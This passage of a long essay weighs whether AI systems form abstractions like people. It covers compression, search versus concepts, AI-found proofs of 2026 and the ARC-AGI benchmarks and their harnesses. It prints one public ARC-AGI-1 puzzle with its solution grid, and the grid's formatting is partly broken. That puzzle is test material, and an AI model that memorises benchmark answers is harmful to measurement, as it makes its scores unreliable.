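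How much evolution contributed depends on what we count. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The weights of Llama3-70B take up about 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. The genome therefore can't contain anything like a language model's store of facts, though it could encode a good learning method and some useful starting assumptions. If we also count the experience of every ancestor whose survival shaped the genome, the total is enormous, and pre-training may look small by comparison.

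The right count depends on the purpose. When comparing two learning methods, it would be unfair to count all of the machine's pre-training but nothing from before the person's birth. An employer who wants a new task done has no reason to count either history. The employer only cares how many more examples the machine needs, given what it learned in pre-training. Developers also have to pre-train a model only once, because they can copy it afterward, whereas every child has to start again.

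The objection is therefore strongest if human level means learning as efficiently as people do, which is Chollet's standard. If it means performing as well as people on a stated range of tasks, a machine can make up for slow learning where data are plentiful. The machine would still fall behind in jobs where each situation is new and few examples exist.

### Correct output from tangled parts

The other main objection is that good predictions may not require good abstractions. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suggest that ordinary training tends to leave a network with several disconnected versions of one concept, and to mix up concepts that should be independent. They compare the result to badly written software in which programmers have copied the same code into many places, so correcting one copy leaves the others unchanged.

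Their main experiment uses networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network receives the position of a point and returns its colour, so running it on every point produces the whole image. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors looked at 15 pictures at a time and chose which should be the parents of the next generation. Nobody set out to make a skull. The researchers then trained a network with the same layout, starting from random weights, in the usual way to copy the picture until the two skulls looked identical.

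The two networks were very different inside. The one from Picbreeder represented the skull's left-right symmetry in its early layers and reused the same information for both sides. The trained one had no symmetry until its last layer and had apparently learned each side separately. Changing single weights in the Picbreeder network opened the mouth wider or made one eye wink. Similar changes to the trained network only distorted the picture.

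Kumar and colleagues see hints of the same problem in language models. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but it was wrong all three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list but failed when the list contained words.

Supporters of the training view can reply that a single picture provides almost no variety in training data. In Li and Webb's experiments, networks learned roles instead of shortcuts when their training data were more varied. Kumar and colleagues accept that a network might unify its concepts after seeing enough skulls, and that GPT-4 may have done so for counting. But they argue that data are always scarce at the frontiers of knowledge, so tangled concepts should do the most harm there. The mathematical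 discoveries of 2026 count against that prediction, although proofs are easier to check than most new ideas, and a system that can recognise a successful attempt can succeed despite many failures.

Their point about compression is harder to answer. The shortest description of one skull needs no separate control for opening the jaw, because the jaw never moves in that picture, but someone who wants to draw a different skull needs that control. Chollet's three points on a line illustrate the same weakness in short descriptions, and more data will help only if they show the relevant parts changing independently. The Picbreeder network had such controls without having trained on other skulls. Kumar and colleagues attribute this partly to the order of discovery, because symmetry appeared long before anything that looked like a skull, and later pictures inherited it. A language model trains on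 arithmetic and calculus at the same time and may develop a separate makeshift arithmetic for each. If Kumar and colleagues are right, machines may need a different course of training even if they never need a separate mechanism for abstraction. Researchers have yet to work out such a course for large models.

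## Whether knowledge and search can replace abstraction

A machine with poor or tangled concepts might still match people if it can store more answers or try more possibilities than they can. Chess programs have worked this way for decades. IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A human master considers a few a second at most, so Deep Blue could win even though Kasparov understood each position far better.

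Speed alone doesn't let a chess program search very deep. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so looking one move further ahead takes about 35 times as much work. In three minutes, Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions, not quite enough to follow every line for seven moves, counting each player's moves separately. It searched deeper by skipping lines that could not change its decision. At best, this technique cuts the number of positions to roughly its square root, which doubles the depth a program can reach in the same time. Knowing one general fact about games, that some lines can't affect the decision, can therefore deepen the search as much as using a computer 36 billion times faster.

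Later programs combined knowledge and search in other proportions. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. Its developers reported in 2018 that it beat the conventional program Stockfish while examining about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer that plays fast online games at grandmaster level without looking ahead. But it learned from about 15 billion evaluations that Stockfish had already produced by searching. In the endgame, a program can rely on memory alone, because tables now give the correct result for every position with up to seven pieces, more than 400 trillion in all. Nobody could store such a table for the whole game, which has something like 10^44 positions.

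If other tasks are like chess, the minimum abstraction a machine needs for human-level performance depends on how much memory and search it can use. A machine with weaker concepts can compensate with more memory and search. The abstraction needed would then fall as computing gets cheaper, at a rate that depends on how much searching a good concept saves.

### What a concept is worth in computing time

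Suppose the shortest solution to a problem is a program of 12 steps, and each step is one of 20 basic operations. There are 20^12 such programs, or about 4.1 quadrillion. A computer that tests a million programs a second would need 130 years to try them all.

Now suppose the computer has already learned four concepts, each a name for a useful group of steps, and these shorten the solution to five steps. It chooses from 24 operations instead of 20, but there are only 24^5, or about 8 million, five-step programs, which it can test in eight seconds.

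Someone with enough money could do without the concepts, since a thousand computers would finish the longer search in 47 days. The trouble starts when the problem gets harder. If both solutions double in length, to 24 steps and ten, the concepts make the difference between a day's work and an impossible task:

| Problem and equipment | Without the four concepts | With them |
|---|---|---|
| 12 basic steps, one computer | 130 years | 8 seconds |
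| 12 basic steps, 1,000 computers | 47 days | less than a hundredth of a second |
| 24 basic steps, 1,000 computers | 530 trillion years | 18 hours |

In the search without concepts, ten times as much computing adds less than one step to the longest solution the computer can find. Cheaper computing therefore makes up for missing concepts on short problems but hardly helps on long ones.

A concept that doesn't fit the problem slows the search. If the four concepts are no use and the solution still takes 12 steps, there are 24^12 programs to try, about nine times as many as before. But if useful concepts keep the solution to five steps, the list could grow to about 1,300 operations, including many useless ones, before the search became as long as the original one.

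The computer also has to find the concepts. Suppose three of them stand for three steps each and the fourth for two, which makes 12 steps when one basic operation is added. If the computer first meets four easy problems that each require just one of these concepts, it can find each concept in fewer than 14,000 attempts. In total, it then needs fewer than 56,000 attempts on the easy problems and 8 million on the hard one, instead of 4.1 quadrillion. This saving depends on meeting the easy problems first, which supports Kumar and colleagues' suspicion that the order of learning matters.

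DreamCoder, a system Kevin Ellis and colleagues introduced in 2020, builds a library of concepts by naming parts that its solutions share, much as Chollet's slides outline. It can find a shared part even when its form differs between solutions, and it keeps the new name only if doing so makes the solutions shorter overall. It also trains a neural network on its solutions, and on random programs built from the library, to predict which functions a new problem will need. The library makes solutions shorter, and the network reduces the number of choices at each step.

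One of DreamCoder's libraries shows how concepts build on each other. DreamCoder learned a function that picks out certain items from a list, used it to define the largest number, and used that to define the nth largest. It could then sort a list with a short program that finds the largest number, then the second largest, and so on. It found this program within minutes, but a blind search using only the original operations would have taken far longer than the age of the universe. However, people had chosen the operations and the problems, and DreamCoder would not have learned to sort without suitable easy problems in the collection.

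### AlexNot and the price of a guided search

AlexNot, the program search that Case and Danger tested on Chollet's puzzles, doesn't use a neural network. It looks for the program that best compresses a puzzle's examples, so it penalises both errors and complexity. Its evolutionary search changes promising programs and keeps the better ones. Pattern-matchers guide the search using core knowledge, the basic notions people have from early childhood, such as movement and counting.

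AlexNot uses only 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, which Case and Danger price at $0.000035. It scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2, close to the 12.6% that won third place in the 2025 contest. ARC Prize gives a cost of $0.20 per puzzle for the contest, about 5,700 times as much. AlexNot's score may be somewhat inflated, because its puzzles are public, while the contest used different puzzles that competitors could not see.

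The full 20 cents would give AlexNot 5,700 times its budget, but a blind search with 20 operations would get fewer than three steps deeper with that increase. AlexNot's search isn't blind and might gain more, but guidance has limits too. In *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, a guided search outperformed brute force by a factor of 235 and still solved only 3.5% of the evaluation puzzles in the first and easier version of the test.

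AlexNot also does not clearly show search replacing abstraction. Its programmers supplied the notions that its pattern-matchers look for, much as people supplied the relations for the Structure-Mapping Engine, and search then combined them. A second version found differential equations, which describe how quantities change over time, in sparse and noisy measurements from physics, the life sciences and business. That is a wide range for a system with no neural network, although people already knew the equations. Case and Danger present AlexNot as a proof of concept and do not want the field to give up neural networks.

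### When repeated attempts are enough

Language models can also make up for limited understanding by making more attempts. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it finds at least one solution is about 50% after 69 attempts and 99% after 459.

These attempts are useful only if something can pick out the right one. Someone who receives 459 business plans, one of them excellent, still has to find it and can't try them all. This is much easier in mathematics, because a program such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in its language. A failed attempt uses some computing time but harms nobody.

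On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Although that success rate would be far too low for building bridges, 372 advances would be an extraordinary output for one mathematician.

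More attempts don't help a model that lacks an idea the solution needs and can't build it from the ideas it has, because each attempt has no chance of success. Problems that require a new concept are therefore the hardest case for the view that search can replace abstraction.

### Using old concepts and making new ones

In one sense, DreamCoder already makes new concepts, because "the nth largest number" was not in its original list. But it could already express that concept with the operations it had, so a search that tried every combination of them would eventually have reached it, even without a name for it.

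Other concepts lie outside the set being searched. A program that looks for laws of physics only among formulas with a single time shared by every observer will never find special relativity, however long it runs, because in special relativity observers moving relative to each other measure different times. Somebody would first have to change the set of formulas the program searches.

The mathematics of late 2026 is the best evidence on how far machines can get with existing concepts. One of OpenAI's October papers proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the error in a formula that estimates how many prime numbers there are up to any number x. The Riemann hypothesis limits this error to about the square root of x, and the quasi-Riemann hypothesis limits it to x raised to some fixed power below 1. Mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new concepts. Quanta Magazine's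 *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof instead found hidden connections between existing ones. Alexander Dunn, a number theorist whose techniques the proof uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

Earlier results by AI systems also drew on human work. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old unit distance conjecture, which concerns points in the plane. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* reports that Fields medalist Tim Gowers said the model used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans". Gowers added that no human should get credit for the solution itself. Anthropic says an earlier result by its model Claude, on the function at the centre of the Riemann hypothesis, drew heavily on a recent series of papers and on a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri.

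Knowledge of a huge literature and the ability to try many combinations were enough for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which the experts had expected to require a new concept. This suggests that we should be wary of claims that other tasks need a conceptual breakthrough, since specialists can misjudge this even in their own field.

It is weaker evidence that a machine can do without abstraction. Noticing that two distant theories have the same structure is what Gentner calls analogy, and some people also call it "abstraction". A blind search through combinations of published theorems would be hopeless, because even ten choices from a list of 100,000 theorems give 10^50 sequences. OpenAI's model must have had some way of telling which combinations were promising, so it was evidently good at seeing where existing concepts applied, though it may have been poor at making new ones.

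### What is new in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The full Riemann hypothesis is harder to judge. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof made with Claude and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean. The organisations responsible for Lean had confirmed it by the next day (Yates 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). Rubinstein (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) ran four further checks. One ran a second, independently written checker on all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the result depends on and found no errors.

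Much of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis uses familiar methods. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate about primes and two well-understood steps that derive the hypothesis from it. The estimate uses theta lifts, a standard way of turning one kind of highly symmetric function into another, and other tools that number theorists have had for decades.

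The proof uses a strangely large number of theta lifts. It links about √x of them in a chain, so an estimate for primes up to a million takes about a thousand. The idea behind the chain goes back to Sergei Stepanov's argument for a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis. That argument relies on multiplicity, roughly how many times over an equation has the same solution, and whole numbers seemed to have no good equivalent. In the new proof, each link of the chain serves as that equivalent. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting the chain's length.

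Whether this counts as a new concept depends on what we mean by abstraction. Every link is a known construction, so the chain combines existing parts. But it also gives mathematicians a substitute for multiplicity where they had none, and if they use it for other problems, they will probably name it and teach it as a separate idea. DreamCoder's library grew in much the same way.

Mathematicians can't yet settle the question because they don't understand the proof well enough. According to Quanta Magazine, experts couldn't make sense of the outline Alpöge posted, and one took it seriously only because of the Lean code. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide in more traditional language, with help from three AI systems, but it reduces the hard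 estimate to thirteen statements it does not prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that also leaves out the crucial arithmetic bound. So far, people can explain mostly the parts that were already well understood.

The proof's length is little evidence either way. Alpöge puts the written version at 60,000 pages but expects most of it to turn out to be unnecessary (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The definitions in the Lean files would be better evidence. If Claude and Alpöge introduced useful concepts, the files should contain definitions that are new to mathematics, that many later steps use, and that make the proof much shorter than it would be if each were written out in full. Lean records which statements depend on which, so researchers could count such definitions without first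 understanding the argument.

It is also hard to tell how much of a new concept came from the machine. Alpöge had been preparing for this problem since he was a student, chose the approach, and steered Claude towards a setting where it might work. According to Quanta Magazine, the result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the AI. The October papers are therefore better evidence of what a model can do with little help than the Riemann proof, which shows what a model and an expert can do together.

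De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people insight, and that the AI proofs have not done so. If the purpose of mathematics is to produce ideas that people can use elsewhere, a proof nobody can follow postpones the work of finding abstractions rather than replacing it. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist whom McBurnett quotes, describes a later stage of this work as giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". But the AI proofs are enough for someone who only wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and hundreds of theorems that assumed it no longer need that condition.

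### Overturning an assumption

Two results in theoretical computer science bear on whether machines can break with accepted ideas. The 3SUM problem asks whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero. Simple methods take about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and for decades researchers assumed that no method could be substantially faster. They used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard too. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted it, along with a similar assumption about finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened.

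The practical gain is tiny. The exponent for 3SUM falls from 2 to 1.9992, which for a list of a billion numbers saves less than 2% of the steps, even if the new method adds no overhead. The result matters because a model found a way around something that most specialists believed and built on. But they had always called it a hypothesis, so anyone could ask whether it was false without first having to notice an assumption the whole field was making unknowingly.

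A month later, a system built by the company Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Specialists had correctly guessed that the conjecture was true but had no proof. The system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, found one on the third day. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it. People can therefore learn from some AI proofs of hard conjectures, so the obscurity of the Riemann proof looks less like a general rule.

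In all these cases, people had already stated the question and agreed on what would count as an answer. When scientists develop a new theory, they often have neither a stated question nor agreement on what would count as an answer.

### Training a model only on the past

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of whether a machine can produce such a theory. According to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (Cheng, 2026), a Chinese article on Hassabis's changing forecasts, the machine would receive only scientific knowledge from before 1901. It would then have to derive, without hints, what Albert Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity, the explanation of the photoelectric effect and E = mc². An ordinary language model can't take this test, because relativity appears thousands of times in its training data.

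Special relativity is a good choice because the evidence for it was already in print. If a passenger on a train moving at 30 metres per second throws a ball forward at 10, someone beside the track sees it move at 40. Newton's mechanics adds speeds in this way for everything. But James Clerk Maxwell's equations give light one fixed speed, and the experiment of Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to find the differences that physicists expected. Einstein kept the fixed speed of light and gave up the idea that time is the same for everyone. Speeds u and v then combine as

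(u + v) / (1 + uv/c²)

where c is the speed of light. For the ball, the result falls short of 40 metres per second by so little that it still rounds to 40 at twelve decimal places. If u is c, the result is c, whatever the speed of the train.

Huxiu's article *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026) predicts that current AI would fail. It argues that a model would detect the contradiction but try to resolve it within the old framework, because it learned all its standards for a reasonable answer from old texts. It adds that a model can generate many hypotheses but can't identify which strange one deserves years of work, and that it has no urge to question a theory that doesn't fit together.

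The last of these points is the weakest, since a person could tell the model to look for what is wrong with physics. The refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis counts somewhat against the first, although that assumption had been stated explicitly. The main difficulty seems to be choosing among hypotheses. Lean could reject Claude's bad ideas about primes within hours, but no program in 1905 could have shown a physicist that time depends on the observer.

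Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, makes a related argument about general relativity, Einstein's later theory of gravity. The paper distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: deduction draws conclusions from a rule, induction infers a rule from many cases, and abduction proposes a new explanation. Zahavy argues that Einstein needed abduction, because he had too few observations to infer the theory by induction and could not deduce the axioms from which deduction starts. Zahavy grants that a language model could plausibly do the deductions once it had the axioms, but holds that it is structurally incapable of proposing them. Zahavy suggests a model that can simulate the physical world and use the simulations to form axioms.

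This also challenges the idea that a good enough compressor will find every useful concept. When there are few observations, a shorter theory saves very few bits, and many other theories save about the same number. Defenders of compression could answer that Einstein was compressing the existing theories as well as the observations, and that one framework for both gravity and motion is shorter than two that conflict.

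The proofs of 2026 do not refute Zahavy, because they start from axioms that mathematicians already accept. But finding a proof takes guessing as well as deduction. Someone has to guess an intermediate statement and then check whether it helps prove the result. Claude's suggestion of a chain of length √x was such a guess. "Structurally incapable" is therefore a strong claim about systems that already make good guesses within a theory. Hassabis's test would measure whether they could also guess a new theory.

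### Why the test is hard to run

Huxiu and Zahavy offer arguments, not experimental results. Some models have been trained only on old texts. Researchers built one family, Ranke-4B, for studying history, using about 80 billion tokens (words or parts of words) written before a cut-off date. The earliest cut-off is 1913, after special relativity but before Einstein completed general relativity. With 4 billion weights, these models are far too small to show much about what the strongest systems could do.

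A larger model would need more text than survives from before 1901, so if it failed to discover relativity, the reason would be unclear. It might be unable to form new concepts, or it might have had too little text to become competent at physics. One way to tell these apart is to test it first on ordinary physics problems from 1900. If it can't solve those, its failure to discover relativity isn't evidence that it can't form new concepts.

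A success would raise the opposite worry, that later knowledge had leaked into the training data. Libraries sometimes list a reprint with a modern introduction under the date of the first edition, and scanned journals can include notes added decades later. One millionth of an 80-billion-token collection is 80,000 tokens, enough for a short book on relativity. Researchers can check for a general leak by asking the model about wars and inventions from after 1901, but a model that can't answer questions about the First World War might still have been trained on a page of later physics.

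Leaks can also occur after pre-training. Developers usually teach a model to follow instructions by training it on example conversations written by present-day people or models. Even a neutral question can reveal part of the answer. For example, asking whether time might pass differently for a moving observer supplies the hardest step toward special relativity.

If the model writes 10,000 theories and a physicist picks out the one that resembles Einstein's, the physicist has made the choice that Huxiu says a machine can't make. To show that it can make this choice itself, the model would have to submit one theory, or a short ranked list, and defend it using only evidence available at the time.

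A single discovery is also a very small sample and a demanding test. Einstein had no more material than other physicists of the time, as Huxiu points out, and the others all failed the test. A model that also failed could still meet most of the proposed standards for human-level intelligence. Researchers would learn more from testing models on many discoveries of different sizes, including modest ones that several people made independently.

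Researchers could also vary the cut-off date of the training data. By 1901, Hendrik Lorentz had used a separate "local time" for moving bodies as a mathematical device, and Henri Poincaré had asked what it means to call two distant events simultaneous. A model trained on their work would need fewer new ideas to reach special relativity than one whose training data ended in 1885. Training the same model with a series of cut-offs would show how much of an idea people have to supply before a machine can complete it.

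## The ARC puzzles as an attempt to set the bar

Problems much smaller than special relativity can show whether a machine finds new ideas. In 2019 François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a set of puzzles that each depend on a small rule the solver has not seen before. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve one. If people find a puzzle easy and a machine fails it, the machine presumably lacks something that people have. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, has since made two more versions, each targeting an ability its makers thought machines still lacked.

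### Grids with a few examples

The first version, ARC-AGI-1, consists of the before-and-after grid puzzles on which ConceptARC was modelled. In one public puzzle, the first grid of each pair has 3 by 3 cells and the second has 9 by 9. To get the second grid, divide it into nine blocks, one for each cell of the first. If that cell is coloured, its block contains a copy of the whole first grid, and otherwise the block stays empty. With # for a coloured cell, the puzzle's new grid and its solution look like this:

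```
  # . #        # . #   . . .   # . #
  # . #        # . #   . . .   # . #
  # # .        # # .   . . .   # # .
```

               # . #   . . .   # . #
               # . #   . . .   # . #
               # # .   . . .   # # .

               # . #   # . #   . . .
               # . #   # . #   . . .
               # # .   # # .   . . .
```

Someone who noticed only that the second grid is three times as wide might enlarge every cell, which would colour 54 cells instead of 36. Solvers now have two attempts to get every cell right.

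Chollet thought machines lacked the ability to adapt to tasks nobody had prepared them for. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), stored solutions don't help because every puzzle is different, and each puzzle has too few examples for ordinary statistical learning. The puzzles require only core knowledge, such as objects and simple geometry. In 2024, researchers at New York University tested 1,729 people online and found an average score of 64% on the harder of the two public sets.

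Machines improved slowly at first. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024). At that rate, they would have reached 85% in about 2088.

In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* puts the cost of the lower score at $200 a puzzle. At the same price per unit of computing, the higher score would have cost about $34,000 a puzzle, so the last 12 points came from using much more search to make up for something the model lacked. The o3 that OpenAI later released scored 60.8% for 50 cents a puzzle.

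The makers conclude that larger models and more text were not enough, and that progress on the puzzles came from training models to reason. They report that in March 2026 the latest models still did poorly on these puzzles when they answered without reasoning. This supports the view that something was missing in 2024, but developers supplied it by changing how they trained and ran existing networks.

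### Harder grids

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format of the first version, but its puzzles take more steps to solve. Its makers thought reasoning models could find one rule but had trouble applying several in sequence or working out what a symbol stood for. For example, a puzzle might contain a key in which the number of holes in a shape stands for a colour. People take about five minutes per puzzle on average, ten times as long as on the first version.

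The foundation tested more than 400 people without special training. Two to ten of them attempted each puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report on that year's contest. At least two people solved each puzzle, so the makers call the set 100% solvable, although the average person scored 60%.

OpenAI's o3 had scored 3%. In December 2025, The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reported that the startup Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles with GPT-5.2, for less than $8 a puzzle. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November 2026.

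The foundation's contests are harder for machines because entries have to run offline on limited hardware. The winner scored 24.03% in 2025. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on hidden puzzles in the results of December 4, 2026. Three other teams passed 85%, the level required for the grand prize.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. Several copies of a language model separately write programs to turn the "before" grids into the "after" grids, and test them on the examples. Another stage inspects these solutions and revises the answers. This resembles the mixture of program search and neural networks that Chollet had proposed, except that the network writes whole programs instead of ranking basic operations. Frieder attributes the score to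 many complementary choices rather than to any single decisive component.

ARC's makers doubt that high scores on the first two versions still measure adaptation to unfamiliar problems. A company can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, which makes the hidden puzzles much more familiar. As evidence, the makers cite Google's Gemini 3, which used the standard ARC code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta) although nobody had given it the code or mentioned ARC. This suggests that its training data included many ARC puzzles, but not that it had practised on millions of imitations.

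Small networks provide better evidence that a machine can score well without being general. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half, only on ARC puzzles. It scored 44% on the first version, far above GPT-4o, but only 7% on the second. In the 2026 contest, another network trained from scratch, with 76 million weights, reached 35.69% on the second version's public leaderboard, more than the previous year's winning score.

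### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with games. Its makers thought machines were still poor at exploring, building a model of what they find, choosing a goal without being told one, and planning how to reach it. A grid puzzle requires only building a model, since it supplies all the evidence and states the task.

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to press keys, see what moves, and work out which shape the keys control and what ends the level. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

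The game tu93, for example, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra an experimental harness in which it could write and run code. Astra first wrote a program that found routes through the maze. It then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what appeared on the screen.

Earlier models often went wrong by keeping a theory that had worked once. besthub.dev's *Why GPT‑5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 Score Below 1% on ARC‑AGI‑3* gives the example of Claude Opus 4.7 in a game called ka59. The model finished the first level in 37 moves using the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. It got stuck on the second level, where shapes have to match exactly, because it kept that theory.

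The designers tried to make every game new, and they used description length to compare pairs of games. Two games were too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, if the separate solutions take 1,000 characters each, a single program that solves both games must be longer than 1,000 characters for the games to count as different. The designers also deliberately made the private games different from the 25 public ones, so practice on the public games should help less than it did with the grids.

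Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. In all, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and the foundation considered a game for the final set of 135 only if at least two people finished every level. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. A machine's score for a level is

(h / a)²

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the machine took. A machine that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. In practice, ARC Prize stops a machine after five times the human number.

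Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so a machine that finishes the first three levels at human pace and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, which can make up for slower play on other levels but not for unfinished ones.

A score of 100% is therefore well above what an average person achieves. People who gave up on a level don't count towards its baseline, so the better players set the baseline on the hardest levels. OpenAI used the public game records to estimate that the average tester scored 48%. Someone who finished every level with about 44% more actions than the baseline would get that score.

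### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, the best of four leading models scored 0.50%. A model would get about that score if it finished only the first of five levels in one of every 13 games, at human pace, and no levels in the others. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 scored 100%. The table separates scores by harness. The Standard harness keeps only the model's own notes, and the Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning.

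| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 | July 9 | 7.78% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2 | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 13 | 49.8% | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17 | 70.3% | 100% |

Progress was fast in both harnesses, but no model in the table has reached human pace with its own notes alone.

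The notes changed over the summer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections. Opus 5 solved five games that no earlier model had solved, four of them at or above human level.

GPT-6 Astra's notes are denser, and Marcus saw in them the symbolic world models he had long called for. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the time, the player's position, that it is carrying nothing, and which way it faces. Another lists a plan as a series of operations: extend one mechanism to length 3, retract another to 2, then shorten the first to 1. Such notes use variables and relations and leave out nearly all of the 4,096 cells on the screen. They come close to several senses of abstraction at once, though a note alone doesn't show how the model arrived at it.

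### One model, two scores

OpenAI had noticed the effect of memory in July, when GPT-5.6 scored far lower on these games than the company expected from its results in mathematics and commercial video games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model kept having to work out the game again, though it could still see its earlier moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters, which is enough for at most 42 pictures of the screen at one character per cell.

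OpenAI changed both settings and ran the public games again. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scores 48% on those games, which would put GPT-5.6's new score not far below an ordinary person's.

OpenAI had an interest in the result, but Chollet largely accepted the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but considers general settings fair if they are open to every customer. ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses.

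The two scores usually quoted for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different amounts of reasoning as well as different harnesses. ARC Prize tested six settings for reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
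| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Extra reasoning effort helped Astra little when its earlier reasoning was preserved but a great deal when it wasn't, perhaps because the model then had to reconstruct its understanding on every move. Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model with no hidden reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which this harness keeps.

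Preserving the reasoning was also cheaper. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in total with the Provider Adapter.

The foundation still wants the Standard harness because that harness treats every company's model alike, and because the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. But the people who set the baseline could remember their reasoning between moves and had no notepad, so neither harness exactly matches their conditions. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing how well people and machines form abstractions. The Standard harness also tests whether the model can put everything it needs into its notes.

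Scores are harder to interpret when the harness contributes more of the method. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 scored 95.35% this way on the public games, with the same weights that had scored 13.3%. However, when a game went badly, the harness replayed it with more reasoning effort and kept the better result.

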